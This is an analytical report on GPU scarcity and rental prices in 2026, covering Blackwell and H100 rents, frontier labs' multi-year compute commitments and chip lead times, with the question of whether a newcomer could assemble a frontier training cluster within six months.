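GPUs were harder to get than even the one-year price suggests. By March 2026, SemiAnalysis found it nearly impossible to rent H100s, H200s or B200s on a contract of any length, yet the going rent for an H100 was still about a fifth lower than in late 2023. A newcomer offering the 2023 price, well above the market rate, would still have found hardly any providers with GPUs to rent out.

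### Blackwell rents in 2026

Blackwell rents rose much faster than H100 rents. In spring 2026, the investor Tunguz (2026) reported a Blackwell rent of $4.08 an hour, up 48% from $2.75 two months earlier. A later Tunguz post cited Ornn's index, which showed the B200 rising from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April. The posts start from different prices, so their figures can't be combined into one series, but in both, the rent reached between $4 and $5 that spring.

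The next table uses only Ornn's spot index. The table's late-November figures come from a report by the Chinese news agency Cailian Press, which SpaceX资讯 (2026) reposted as *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. The peaks are calculated from the percentage falls in that report, and the H200's April price is calculated from the $1.80 gap that Tunguz gives between the two chips.

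| Date in 2026 | B200 | H200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | $2.31 | – | – |
| Late April | $4.95 | $3.15 | – |
| Early September | $6.38 | – | – |
| Peak (B300 in mid-October, the others in early November) | about $9.95 | about $7.80 | about $14.30 |
| Late November | $9.07 | $6.53 | $10.87 |
| Early December | $8.92 | – | – |

By late November, rental prices had fallen from their peaks by 8.8% for the B200, 16% for the H200 and 24% for the B300. Renting a B200 still cost nearly four times as much as in early March.

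The September and December prices come from a TechCrunch article that the Ukrainian site InternetUA translated as *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026). The article also gives SemiAnalysis's B200 price, which rose from $5.52 to $6.62 over the same three months. Ornn's December price is $2.30 higher than SemiAnalysis's. That gap is more than twice the B200's fall from its peak on Ornn's index, so small changes on one index are weak evidence about the whole market.

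The rise would have increased the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations from $72 million at Ornn's price in early March to $283 million at its price in late November, if anyone had rented out a whole cluster at the spot rate. These figures assume the run would use 13,000 B200s for 100 days, or 31 million GPU-hours.

A newcomer could have saved money by using older chips. A B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100, but in late November it rented for more than three times what an H100 had in mid-October. The same run would have cost about $190 million on H100s at $2.74 an hour. SemiAnalysis noted in the spring that H100s could still be the cheapest choice for training, while the newest systems were best for serving large models.

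### Signs of scarcity besides price

In early 2026, SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s and found that half the providers it asked were sold out. Most of the market had no GPUs of that generation coming off contract. Lead times for new Blackwell clusters extended into June or July, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. A new buyer with plenty of money in March would have had to wait about five months for unbooked capacity, unless it could persuade someone to give up a place.

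Providers also became choosier about customers and could ask for more money in advance, changes that hourly prices don't show. CoreWeave introduced a three-year minimum for smaller customers, and some other large neoclouds stopped renting out single servers. Some AI companies agreed to prepay over 20% on contracts of four years or more, which had been unusual.

Existing customers held on to their chips. Some renewed their H100 contracts at the same rate they had signed two or three years earlier, and some extended them to 2028. Others divided their clusters and sublet the parts. The large AI developers renewed too, so their older GPUs did not come back on the market when new ones arrived.

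Buyers who could not wait paid far more than the usual rent. SemiAnalysis reported customers competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's spot market, more than three times the spring price that Tunguz reported. So a high bid could get a few GPUs even during the shortage. Training a frontier model this way would have been expensive, as 31 million GPU-hours at $14 come to $437 million. Amazon can also take spot machines back at short notice.

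The shortage extended to older chips. Ornn's paper reports that 74% of A100s, the generation before the H100, were in use on 1 March 2026 and 90% on 1 September. Providers were listing 13% more A100s by then, so customers were renting about 37% more of them than six months earlier. These figures cover only the on-demand providers that Ornn tracks. They suggest that customers who could not get or afford newer chips were renting A100s instead, although Ornn does not establish why A100 use rose.

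Small customers also paid more than large ones. In autumn 2026, SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company and rents out some of its GPUs, charged $15 to $15.50 an hour for small clusters of Blackwell chips. Large customers such as Anthropic and Google paid about $10 to $12. This gap disappeared within a few weeks in November, which would not normally happen with a bulk discount. Such a discount could still explain part of the gap, because one large contract takes less work to sell than dozens of small ones and makes it easier for the seller to borrow money.

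### The cooling in November and December 2026

In the last week of November, SemiAnalysis told its clients that SpaceX had cut the small-cluster price by 20 to 35%, to $10 to $12. Small customers would pay about the same as large ones. The note was not public, and neither SpaceX nor Anthropic had confirmed its contents when the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 covered it in *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026).

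Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, quotes the SemiAnalysis note as describing "signs of a broader pricing cooldown". SpaceX may have moved earlier than other providers because most of its leases are short and it expects a large delivery of newer chips in 2027. Such a provider loses money on every GPU idle between tenants and has less time to wait for a better offer.

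At the start of December, brokers told The Information that some AI developers were quietly reselling compute they had rented. One was a well-known startup that earns tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business, according to McKay (2026), in *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute*. A server broker, who would earn a commission on such deals, also predicted that developers would rent out their clusters between training runs. Those clusters would suit a newcomer better than most of what is on offer, because they already have the network that training needs.

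The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply of hardware in the last weeks of November. A newcomer could buy unsold servers without waiting for Nvidia to make the chips, but would still need a building with enough power to run them.

Other evidence pointed the other way. The B200's implied rent rose 4.7% to $9.52 in the week to 28 November, while the B300's fell 5.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Ornn's head of markets told TechCrunch that on-demand rents had dipped once, around the time new US rules restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Silicon Data, another index provider, saw no effect on demand. McKay notes that the indices rely mostly on data from neoclouds, so they could miss a change at the hyperscalers, which account for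 most of the demand for GPUs. In November, The Information was still reporting that some startups were finding it harder to lease enough compute.

Some of these reports may be consistent with each other. McKay writes that the price of multi-year contracts had fallen considerably, while spot rents were fairly steady. A spot price depends on how many GPUs are free today. A three-year price also depends on what customers expect GPUs to be worth in 2028 and 2029, so it can drop as soon as they expect more supply, even if few GPUs are available now. In that case, a newcomer who will sign for three years gets a lower price sooner than one who wants GPUs for 100 days.

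It is uncertain whether rents will keep falling. Phillips (2026) points out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices moved opposite to GPU rents during 2026. Between late August and late November, Ornn's B200 index rose 48% while Anthropic's price per million tokens fell from $1.46 to $0.75. A company that rents GPUs and sells tokens can afford this only if each GPU produces many more tokens than before, or if the company started with a large profit margin.

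Growth in customers' spending had also slowed. Ramp, which handles spending for tens of thousands of American companies, found that their spending on tokens rose 42% in July but only 1.5% over August and September together, and 1.65% in October. Growth then picked up, and in the week to 15 November spending was 12% higher than a month earlier.

Lenders were becoming more cautious too. Cailian Press reported that Hewlett Packard Enterprise's financing arm would not lend to specialised AI cloud startups, and that smaller neoclouds without long contracts were under the most pressure. A newcomer who can pay cash in advance would appeal to these neoclouds, perhaps more than an established startup with little money. But a small neocloud is unlikely to have 13,000 connected B200s, let alone 13,000 that are available to rent.

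### Small deployments and large connected clusters

On 28 November, Musk posted that deployments of up to about 5,000 GPUs were getting cheaper, while tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, some significantly. He added that SpaceX's average rent per GPU was rising, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026).

Musk benefits if people believe large clusters are scarce. Parekh writes that income from Anthropic and Google made it possible for SpaceX to sell shares to the public in June 2026, and both customers have contracts that either side can end with 90 days' notice. A belief in scarcity gives these customers more reason to renew and investors less reason to worry. Musk's statement that small deployments are getting cheaper is more credible, because it goes against his interest and matches the reported price cut.

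Gavin Baker, an early investor in Nvidia, gives some support to the claim about large clusters. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026) reports that he said in early December that companies looking for at least 1,024 GPUs could not find enough, even when they offered more than November prices. Baker also gains if people think GPUs are scarce. Still, a difference between small and large deployments makes sense, because a startup with a few hundred spare GPUs can add to the supply of small deployments overnight, but not of large clusters.

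SpaceX's offer of the 50,000 H200s that Anthropic is giving up doesn't fit the pattern. SpaceX was looking for a new tenant at about $5 an hour per chip, 23% below Ornn's price for the H200. The offer suggests that Musk's description is too simple, but it doesn't rule out rising rents for large Blackwell clusters, because H200s are older chips and these would not be available until early 2027.

A newcomer in December 2026 could probably rent a few hundred GPUs within days, which it could not have counted on in March. At the new small-cluster price, it could hope for at most about 5,000 Blackwell chips, which would cost $120 million to $144 million for 100 days. With a fast enough network, those chips could perform about 4 × 10^25 operations in that time, roughly twice what training Claude 3.7 Sonnet seems to have needed. But Musk later specified that only deployments that did not need high-speed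 networking were getting cheaper, so they may be unsuitable for a training run of any size.

No index gives a price for 30,000 or 100,000 connected GPUs for delivery next month. An index can cover a large number of GPUs, but they are spread across many separate rentals. A newcomer can multiply the hourly price by 30,000 to get a rough minimum hourly budget, but this doesn't show whether a cluster of that size is available.

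Futures markets cannot fill this gap. The exchange operator CME planned to start trading futures on H100 and B200 rents on 5 October 2026, according to *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026). Intercontinental Exchange, a rival operator, announced similar contracts based on Ornn's index, which will pay buyers cash if rents rise but will not deliver GPUs. They would protect a newcomer's budget during a six-month search but would not shorten the search.

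Clusters of the size a frontier developer needs are mostly rented in a separate part of the market. SemiAnalysis says AI developers rent blocks of 50 or 100 MW, enough for about 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on contracts of four or five years. At an illustrative $5 per GPU-hour, 24,000 GPUs would cost $4.2 billion over four years. The developers sign early enough to influence the choice of storage and networking, so a cluster may be rented before a newcomer could see it advertised.

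## What contracts and company filings show about capacity already committed

AI developers sign contracts for large clusters before anyone has built them, mainly because of how providers raise the money. A provider rarely has enough cash to build a cluster, so it borrows, and the lender wants to know who will pay the rent. The provider tends to find a tenant first, take the signed contract to a lender, and then order the chips and equip the building. As a result, a cluster may be leased a year or more before it starts running.

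### How a large capacity contract works

A large contract usually runs for at least four years and sets a minimum payment that the tenant owes whether or not it uses the chips. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon include a true-up, meaning that Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less than it promised, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Payments generally begin when the provider hands over the capacity, often in several blocks, or tranches. The tenant may also pay part of the price in advance, so the provider has to borrow less.

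Anthropic can end its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, and it can cancel some tranches that Microsoft fails to deliver. Its lease with SpaceX runs to May 2029 but is much easier to end, with a 90-day notice period, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

Lenders care about the minimum payment because a short rental may not cover the loan. Suppose a cluster of 29,000 H100s, the number needed for a run of 10^26 operations, costs $2 billion to build, and the provider borrows $1.6 billion for four years at 9%. The provider must repay $494 million a year, in equal installments. A tenant who takes the cluster for 100 days at $4 per GPU-hour pays about $280 million, a little over half of the first year's repayment, and the provider must then find other tenants for more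 than three and a half years. A tenant who commits to four years at $3 per GPU-hour pays $762 million a year, which covers the repayments, electricity and staff. The lender will prefer the four-year tenant despite the lower price, as long as it believes the tenant will still be paying in the fourth year.

Good credit makes little difference to the hourly cost. In this example, borrowing at 6% instead of 12% saves $65 million a year, or 26 cents per GPU-hour. Good credit matters more for getting a loan at all.

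Investors also watch the tenants' finances. On 8 October 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, below the figure of about $70 billion that had been circulating. CoreWeave and Oracle both rent capacity to OpenAI. Their shares fell 8% and 6% respectively that day, according to *The Other Side of the Headline* (2026) by Cape Fear Advisors, a newsletter that compares company filings. The timing fits the idea that a provider is worth less when its largest tenant looks less able to pay, though it doesn't prove that the report caused the falls.

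A newcomer with enough cash can avoid the credit problem by paying most of the rent in advance, so that the provider needs little or no loan, but this doesn't get the cluster built sooner. Anthropic signed its contract with Microsoft in November 2025 for capacity starting in November 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, which it expected to come online from 2027. A newcomer who signed similar contracts would have waited well over six months for the capacity.

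### Suppliers that finance their customers

Fast-growing AI developers often lack the credit for such contracts and rely on that of larger companies. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American compute infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind this construction, much of which lenders arranged before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026. Broadcom partly backed about $35 billion of debt for chips, and Google supported $15.2 billion of data center loans.

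*Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes each company's role in the chip deal. Google sells the chips and owns part of Anthropic. Broadcom designs the chips and guarantees debt. The investment firm Apollo sponsors the separate company at the centre of the deal and would take the first losses if that company failed. Anthropic's suppliers therefore lose money if Anthropic can't pay, which gives them a reason to keep supplying it.

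According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Broadcom may also finance up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent in return for notes, or promises to repay, with 9% interest that accumulates instead of being due in cash. After five years at that rate, Anthropic would owe 54% more than it borrowed. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Amazon has a credit facility for Anthropic that becomes available as Amazon meets targets for delivering compute.

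A chip maker can also buy shares in its customer. Suppose it invests $10 billion in a developer, which adds $20 billion from other investors and buys $30 billion of the maker's chips. If the chips cost $10 billion to produce, the maker has spent $20 billion, received $30 billion and still owns the shares. This is similar to giving the customer a discount in exchange for shares. Critics call such deals circular because they make demand look stronger than it would be without the maker's money.

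In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of its systems. Nvidia later warned its shareholders that the letter might not lead to a final agreement. In October 2025, AMD, a rival chip maker, gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages that depend on OpenAI's purchases of up to 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and on AMD's share price.

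These investments can help or hurt a newcomer. A chip maker that owns part of OpenAI has a reason to serve OpenAI first when chips are scarce. But it also benefits from having more large customers, so it might finance a promising newcomer too. A buyer who wants to train one model and then leave the market has less to offer such an investor.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's filings for its planned public share offering are the most detailed evidence of what a frontier developer has committed to. At the start of November 2026, the company reported about $895.4 billion in future commitments, almost all for compute and infrastructure. They include purchases and leases, some for facilities that have not opened.

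Of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in AI commitments, about $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. The total is therefore mostly for capacity in later years, much of which doesn't exist yet, and is a poor measure of how many of today's chips are taken.

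The filing also has some of the best evidence on buying compute quickly. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter of 2026, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It attributed this mainly to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations and $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments. According to the filing, the short-term compute "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under multi-year contracts (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

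Anthropic did not say how much more it paid. If the premium was only 13%, the extra cost would roughly equal the whole loss. The $5.0 billion is about half of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure that quarter. Even at $10 per GPU-hour, that sum would have paid for about 226,000 GPUs running around the clock for three months.

So at least one buyer, Anthropic, got frontier-scale compute without a multi-year commitment. But Anthropic is one of the best-known customers in the industry, and much of the capacity may have come from a single supplier, SpaceX. The SpaceX lease costs $1.25 billion a month, so it would make up $3.75 billion of the $5.0 billion if Anthropic counts it as short-term. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity in data centers dedicated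 to its own use. That could eventually free some short-term capacity for other buyers.

### OpenAI's contracts and the trillion-dollar totals

OpenAI has not published a comparable filing, so its contracts are known mainly from press reports and from announcements by the company and its suppliers. The table compares OpenAI's four main contracts with Anthropic's three largest cloud minimums.

| Customer and supplier | Size | Signed | Period |
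|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Oracle | about $300 billion | 2025 | about five years from 2027, according to press reports |
| OpenAI, Microsoft | $250 billion | October 2025 | not disclosed |
| OpenAI, Amazon | $138 billion | November 2025 and February 2026 | seven years for the first $38 billion, eight for the rest |
| OpenAI, CoreWeave | up to $22.4 billion | March to September 2025 | first part runs to October 2030 |
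| Anthropic, Google | at least $121.3 billion | March 2026 | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Anthropic, Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | April 2026 | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Anthropic, Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2025 | November 2026 to June 2033 |

OpenAI began using Amazon's existing capacity as soon as it signed in November 2025, while its contract with Oracle was for data centers that Oracle still had to build. A large contract can therefore provide some compute immediately if the supplier already has chips it is willing to assign to the customer.

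OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the value of the compute contracts that outsiders can count. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts signed contracts at $1.57 trillion in mid-November, including $730.4 billion for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. The next largest customers are Microsoft, with $70.9 billion, and Meta, with $65.2 billion. Both own enormous numbers of chips, so their contracts suggest that even hyperscalers want more capacity than they own.

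*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a larger total, which Bloomberg compiled in late October 2026. It counts more than $3 trillion in future spending by Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. About $1.3 trillion is for future leases, some lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders, including buildings, equipment and energy. Alphabet has committed more than $1 trillion, and Meta more than $800 billion. The total also includes items unrelated to data centers, such as Meta's consumer hardware and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon.

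Adding the $1.57 trillion to the $3 trillion would count some capacity twice. When Anthropic promises to rent chips from Google, and Google orders chips to fulfil that promise, the rent is in one total and the order is in the other. The figures are more useful for showing who has already booked future supply. The five companies' equipment orders are too large for a newcomer with a few billion dollars to affect, and two AI developers have booked a large part of what the cloud companies will build with that equipment.

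### How firm the commitments are

Totals like these change quickly, partly because people define them differently. Parekh cited a figure of $517 billion for Anthropic in early September 2026. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a range of $542 billion to $567 billion, calculated from the filing of 26 October. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) includes chip leases from the same filing and gives a total of up to $750 billion. A week later, Anthropic reported $895.4 billion. OpenAI told investors in February that it would spend about $600 billion on compute, and by July the figure was $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). These were plans, and OpenAI's contracts add up to less than $856 billion by AIStockWire's count.

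Anthropic may never spend some of its $895.4 billion in commitments. Contracts worth $213.8 billion either include termination rights that can already be used or depend on conditions, such as the supplier securing funding, a site or regulatory approval. Only $4.3 billion of that $213.8 billion is due in the first 12 months, so the near-term commitments are much firmer than the later ones. The $895.4 billion excludes $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements without a fixed price.

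According to a Broadcom filing reported by Tom's Hardware, Anthropic can use 3.5 gigawatts of new TPU capacity from 2027 only if its business continues to do well. AIStockWire's total is also uncertain because it counts contracts at face value, including those that only set a maximum. AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, but most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms.

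Filings also don't fully show who has signed with whom. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which both sides named. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, but its prospectus doesn't name Akamai. Notice periods are especially hard to find, and without them an outsider can't tell whether a cluster could become available in three months or only in 2033.

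A contract that can't be canceled is sometimes at least as good for a newcomer as one that can. When a tenant cancels, the provider can rent the chips to someone else. But a tenant that can't cancel still owes the rent if its business slows, so it has a strong reason to sublet. Anthropic could be in this position, because many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. As of June 2026, its customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, while it had promised its cloud suppliers at least $475 billion. A fall in demand for AI could quickly put large amounts of capacity on the market, even under contracts that nobody can cancel.

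A supplier's failure would have the opposite effect. Commitments from AI developers to the neocloud Nscale reached 3,133 times its yearly revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors, so Nscale depends on outside money to build what it has promised. If a supplier like this delivers late, its customer may turn to the short-term market for compute and bid against the newcomer.

### How much of the world's compute is out of reach

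Contracts mostly cover future capacity, but a newcomer with six months needs chips that already exist or are about to be delivered. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates who was using the existing chips at the end of 2025. It measures compute in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total peak speed, so that different types of chips can be added together.

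| User | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.9 gigawatts of disclosed data center capacity, converted using chip specifications |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | about 500,000 at one Amazon site, and an OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's total at 1.4 gigawatts |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | two data centers in Memphis and some smaller sites |
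| Google DeepMind | just under half of Google's 4 million | Google's statement that its cloud business uses about half |
| Meta's AI lab | roughly half of Meta's total, and fewer than OpenAI | outside estimates of how Meta divides its chips |
| World | 12 to 16 million in operation | chips sold by mid-2025 or by the end of September, allowing for installation time |

These five developers together probably used under half of the world's compute. The estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable part of this finding because it starts from the company's own disclosure. The shares for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are close to guesses, and a longer delay between sale and installation would raise the five developers' combined share.

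The share has probably also grown since then, because OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's grew about threefold. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's compute, and their compute kept multiplying each year by a factor one-third larger than the world's, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute, so ownership is distributed differently from use. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Meta about a tenth. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a much wider range, with one company possibly owning 10% to 40% of the AI chips in data centers. By either estimate, a newcomer who wants a large cluster has to deal with a few owners.

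Most of the chips that the leading developers don't use are already used for other work. Google and Meta use many of theirs to choose which posts, videos and advertisements people see, and these systems bring in much of the revenue that pays for the chips. Smaller AI companies and businesses working on images, biology or robotics use others to train models or run openly available ones. Much of the capacity that cloud providers rent out is under long-term contract. At the end of September 2026, Amazon's cloud business had about $578 billion in signed orders that it had not yet fulfilled.

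Owners of compute may also be unwilling to help a new competitor. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its compute, also compete with it and could put their own needs first. All three own part of Anthropic and would share in its success, so a newcomer in which they own nothing has even more reason to worry.

Existing commitments matter more for larger requests. The 29,000 H100s needed for a run of 10^26 operations were about 0.2% of the compute operating at the end of 2025. Google could have provided that much compute by reassigning 0.7% of its chips, which might only have delayed some internal projects. A newcomer who wanted 290,000 H100s would have needed about 7% of Google's chips, and Google would have had to take much of that capacity from paying cloud customers, its advertising systems or DeepMind.

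## How long it takes to get new chips

A newcomer who cannot get chips from an existing owner has to order new ones. By late November 2026, a new order of B300s took six to nine months to arrive. Making a GPU takes about four of those months, and the buyer spends the rest waiting behind customers who ordered earlier.

### From wafer to working server

A GPU starts as a wafer, which is a disc of silicon. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC prints logic dies on it, the small rectangles of circuitry that do the calculations. Ordinary memory cannot supply data to the dies fast enough, so each GPU also contains stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC joins logic and memory in a step called advanced packaging. Its method, CoWoS, puts them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them (Epoch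 AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026).

Nvidia designs the GPUs, orders the parts and decides who gets the finished product. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro build the GPUs into servers.

| Step | Who controls it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | TSMC | about 16 weeks before the chip ships |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | at least 8 weeks before the chip ships |
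| Advanced packaging | TSMC | about 8 weeks before the chip ships |
| Server assembly and delivery | server makers, using chips from Nvidia | 2 weeks from order for some stocked models, often 12 to 16 for others |
| Installation and testing | the buyer or its cloud provider | a few weeks if all goes well, much longer if not |

The timings for the first three steps come from Epoch AI, which used them to match component production to later chip sales. They are rough averages, and a particular order can take longer.

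The scarcest component limits how many GPUs Nvidia can ship. Suppose that each month TSMC can make logic dies for 1.5 million GPUs and package 1.1 million, while the memory makers supply enough HBM for 900,000. Nvidia can then ship 900,000 a month. If customers have already ordered 4.5 million, a new buyer waits five months. More logic dies or packaging capacity would not shorten the wait, but 10% more memory would cut it to about four and a half months.

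After delivery, the buyer has to get the servers working. Liu, Gardizy and Ma of The Information report that OpenAI, Meta and their cloud providers struggled for much of 2025 to set up Blackwell servers and run them reliably. These companies are among the most experienced buyers in the world. The servers are more familiar now, but a newcomer's engineers may be installing them for the first time.

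### Where extra money could speed up production

In 2025, the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. These figures come from Epoch AI, which estimated how many chips each company had made, worked out the components those chips needed, and divided by the world's supply. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI video, repeats them.

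Both halves of that calculation are uncertain. Epoch AI inferred the number of chips from revenue and likely prices. It used outside estimates of TSMC's packaging capacity, which TSMC does not publish, and based the supply of HBM on Micron's statements about the size of the market. Epoch AI's Components Explorer gives somewhat lower shares, at 80 to 85% of packaging after TSMC expanded its capacity, and 11% of logic. But the gap between logic and the other two components is far too large for errors in these estimates to explain.

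Manufacturers make HBM and advanced packaging almost exclusively for AI, so AI chip designers would use most of both even if there were plenty. Their high share therefore does not prove a shortage. Better evidence is that all three memory makers had effectively sold out by May 2026, and that large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

The shares are more useful for estimating how much chip designers could gain by outbidding others. If the four designers already use 90% of the HBM, buying all the rest would give them only 11% more. To double their share of logic from 12% to 24%, they would need to take about one in seven of the wafers used by makers of phones, computers and other products. In 2025, the designers could therefore have got more logic quickly by paying more, but they would have had no memory for the additional dies.

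A newcomer also doesn't buy the memory for its GPUs directly. It can offer Nvidia more for a GPU, and Nvidia can offer SK Hynix more for memory, but SK Hynix has to build new production lines before it can increase its total supply.

### The memory shortage in 2026

Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became the tighter limit. Demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) more than doubles in 2026, according to TrendForce's *AI Server Industry Analysis-2Q26*, partly because each new chip needs more of it. A B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as an H200. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

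Memory makers could convert lines that produce ordinary memory for phones and computers to HBM. But Sean (2026) reports in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* that HBM requires three to four times as many wafers as ordinary memory, and that the lines that stack it expand slowly. TrendForce, a market research firm, expects the average HBM price to rise from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit in 2027.

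At those prices, the memory in a B300 would cost about $8,500 instead of $3,800. At the late-November rental price of $10.87 an hour, the chip's owner would earn back the extra $4,700 in 18 days, not counting running costs. Frontier developers can easily afford the extra cost, which is one reason high memory prices have not ended the shortage.

### Lead times for orders placed in 2026

The most detailed lead times for late 2026 come from the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times. New orders took 26 to 40 weeks for the B300 and 14 to 26 weeks for the GB300, a rack-scale system that combines Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia's own processors. *Nvidia B300 Orders Now Face Waits of Up to 40 Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) relays these figures from TrendForce, and *英伟达B300 GPU交期大幅拉长 消费显卡产能恐遭进一步挤压* (东方财富网, 2026) gives the same ones. Existing orders were largely unaffected by the longer delays.

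The wait may be even longer than 40 weeks. According to the same report, most orders from the previous two quarters should arrive in the second or third quarter of 2027. An order placed in June 2026 that arrives in April 2027 will have taken about 43 weeks.

American resellers described a wider range of waits in September. In *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026), one said that the server makers Dell and MSI were quoting 12 to 16 weeks, while Supermicro could ship some models in two weeks because it had risked buying stock in advance. An employee of another reseller said that business customers might wait eight to 12 months. Stock that ships in two weeks is more likely to fill a few racks than the cluster of 13,000 B200s needed for a training run of 10^26 operations.

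Vendors often quote 36 to 52 weeks for data center GPUs. This range fits the slowest cases in these reports but is too pessimistic as a general figure. Vendors also have a reason to exaggerate, because a buyer who expects a year's wait is more likely to order immediately or pay extra for whatever the vendor has in stock.

A newcomer with a six-month (26-week) deadline would have 12 weeks to install and test GB300s that arrive after 14 weeks. B300s would arrive at the deadline or up to 14 weeks after it.

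### How small a newcomer's order is

In June 2026, JPMorgan estimated that AI chip shipments would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, according to an article in The Information that Parekh quotes. Deloitte expected fewer than 20 million generative AI chips in 2026, which is consistent with JPMorgan's figure.

The industry ships 16.3 million chips a year, which is 13,000 about every seven hours. The 130,000 B200s needed for a run of 10^27 operations equal about three days of shipments. This comparison understates the difficulty for a newcomer, because some of the chips in the total are less powerful than a B200. But it does show that the world makes plenty of chips for one training run, so a newcomer's problem is its place in the queue.

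The queue is long because customers want far more than Nvidia can deliver. In August 2026, Nvidia told investors that it expected revenue to grow by about 70% the following year, and that its customers' forecasts implied revenue would double. Martin puts the difference at more than $100 billion. Some of that demand may not be real, since customers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to ask for more than they need.

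### How Nvidia decides whom to serve

A manufacturer with too many orders can raise its price until enough customers drop out, or keep the price and choose whom to serve. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in an April 2026 interview that his company allocates chips first come, first served, and does not sell to the highest bidder (Liang, *Nvidia says GPU allocation follows first-come, first-served principle, not highest bidder*).

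According to a longer summary that user nl posted on the forum SemiWiki, Nvidia looks at a customer's forecast and purchase order, checks whether the customer's data center is ready, and then allocates chips by order date. A customer whose site is unfinished may drop down the list, so a newcomer also needs a building with power. Huang added that Nvidia does not raise a quoted price when demand rises. If that is accurate, offering double the price would not help a newcomer.

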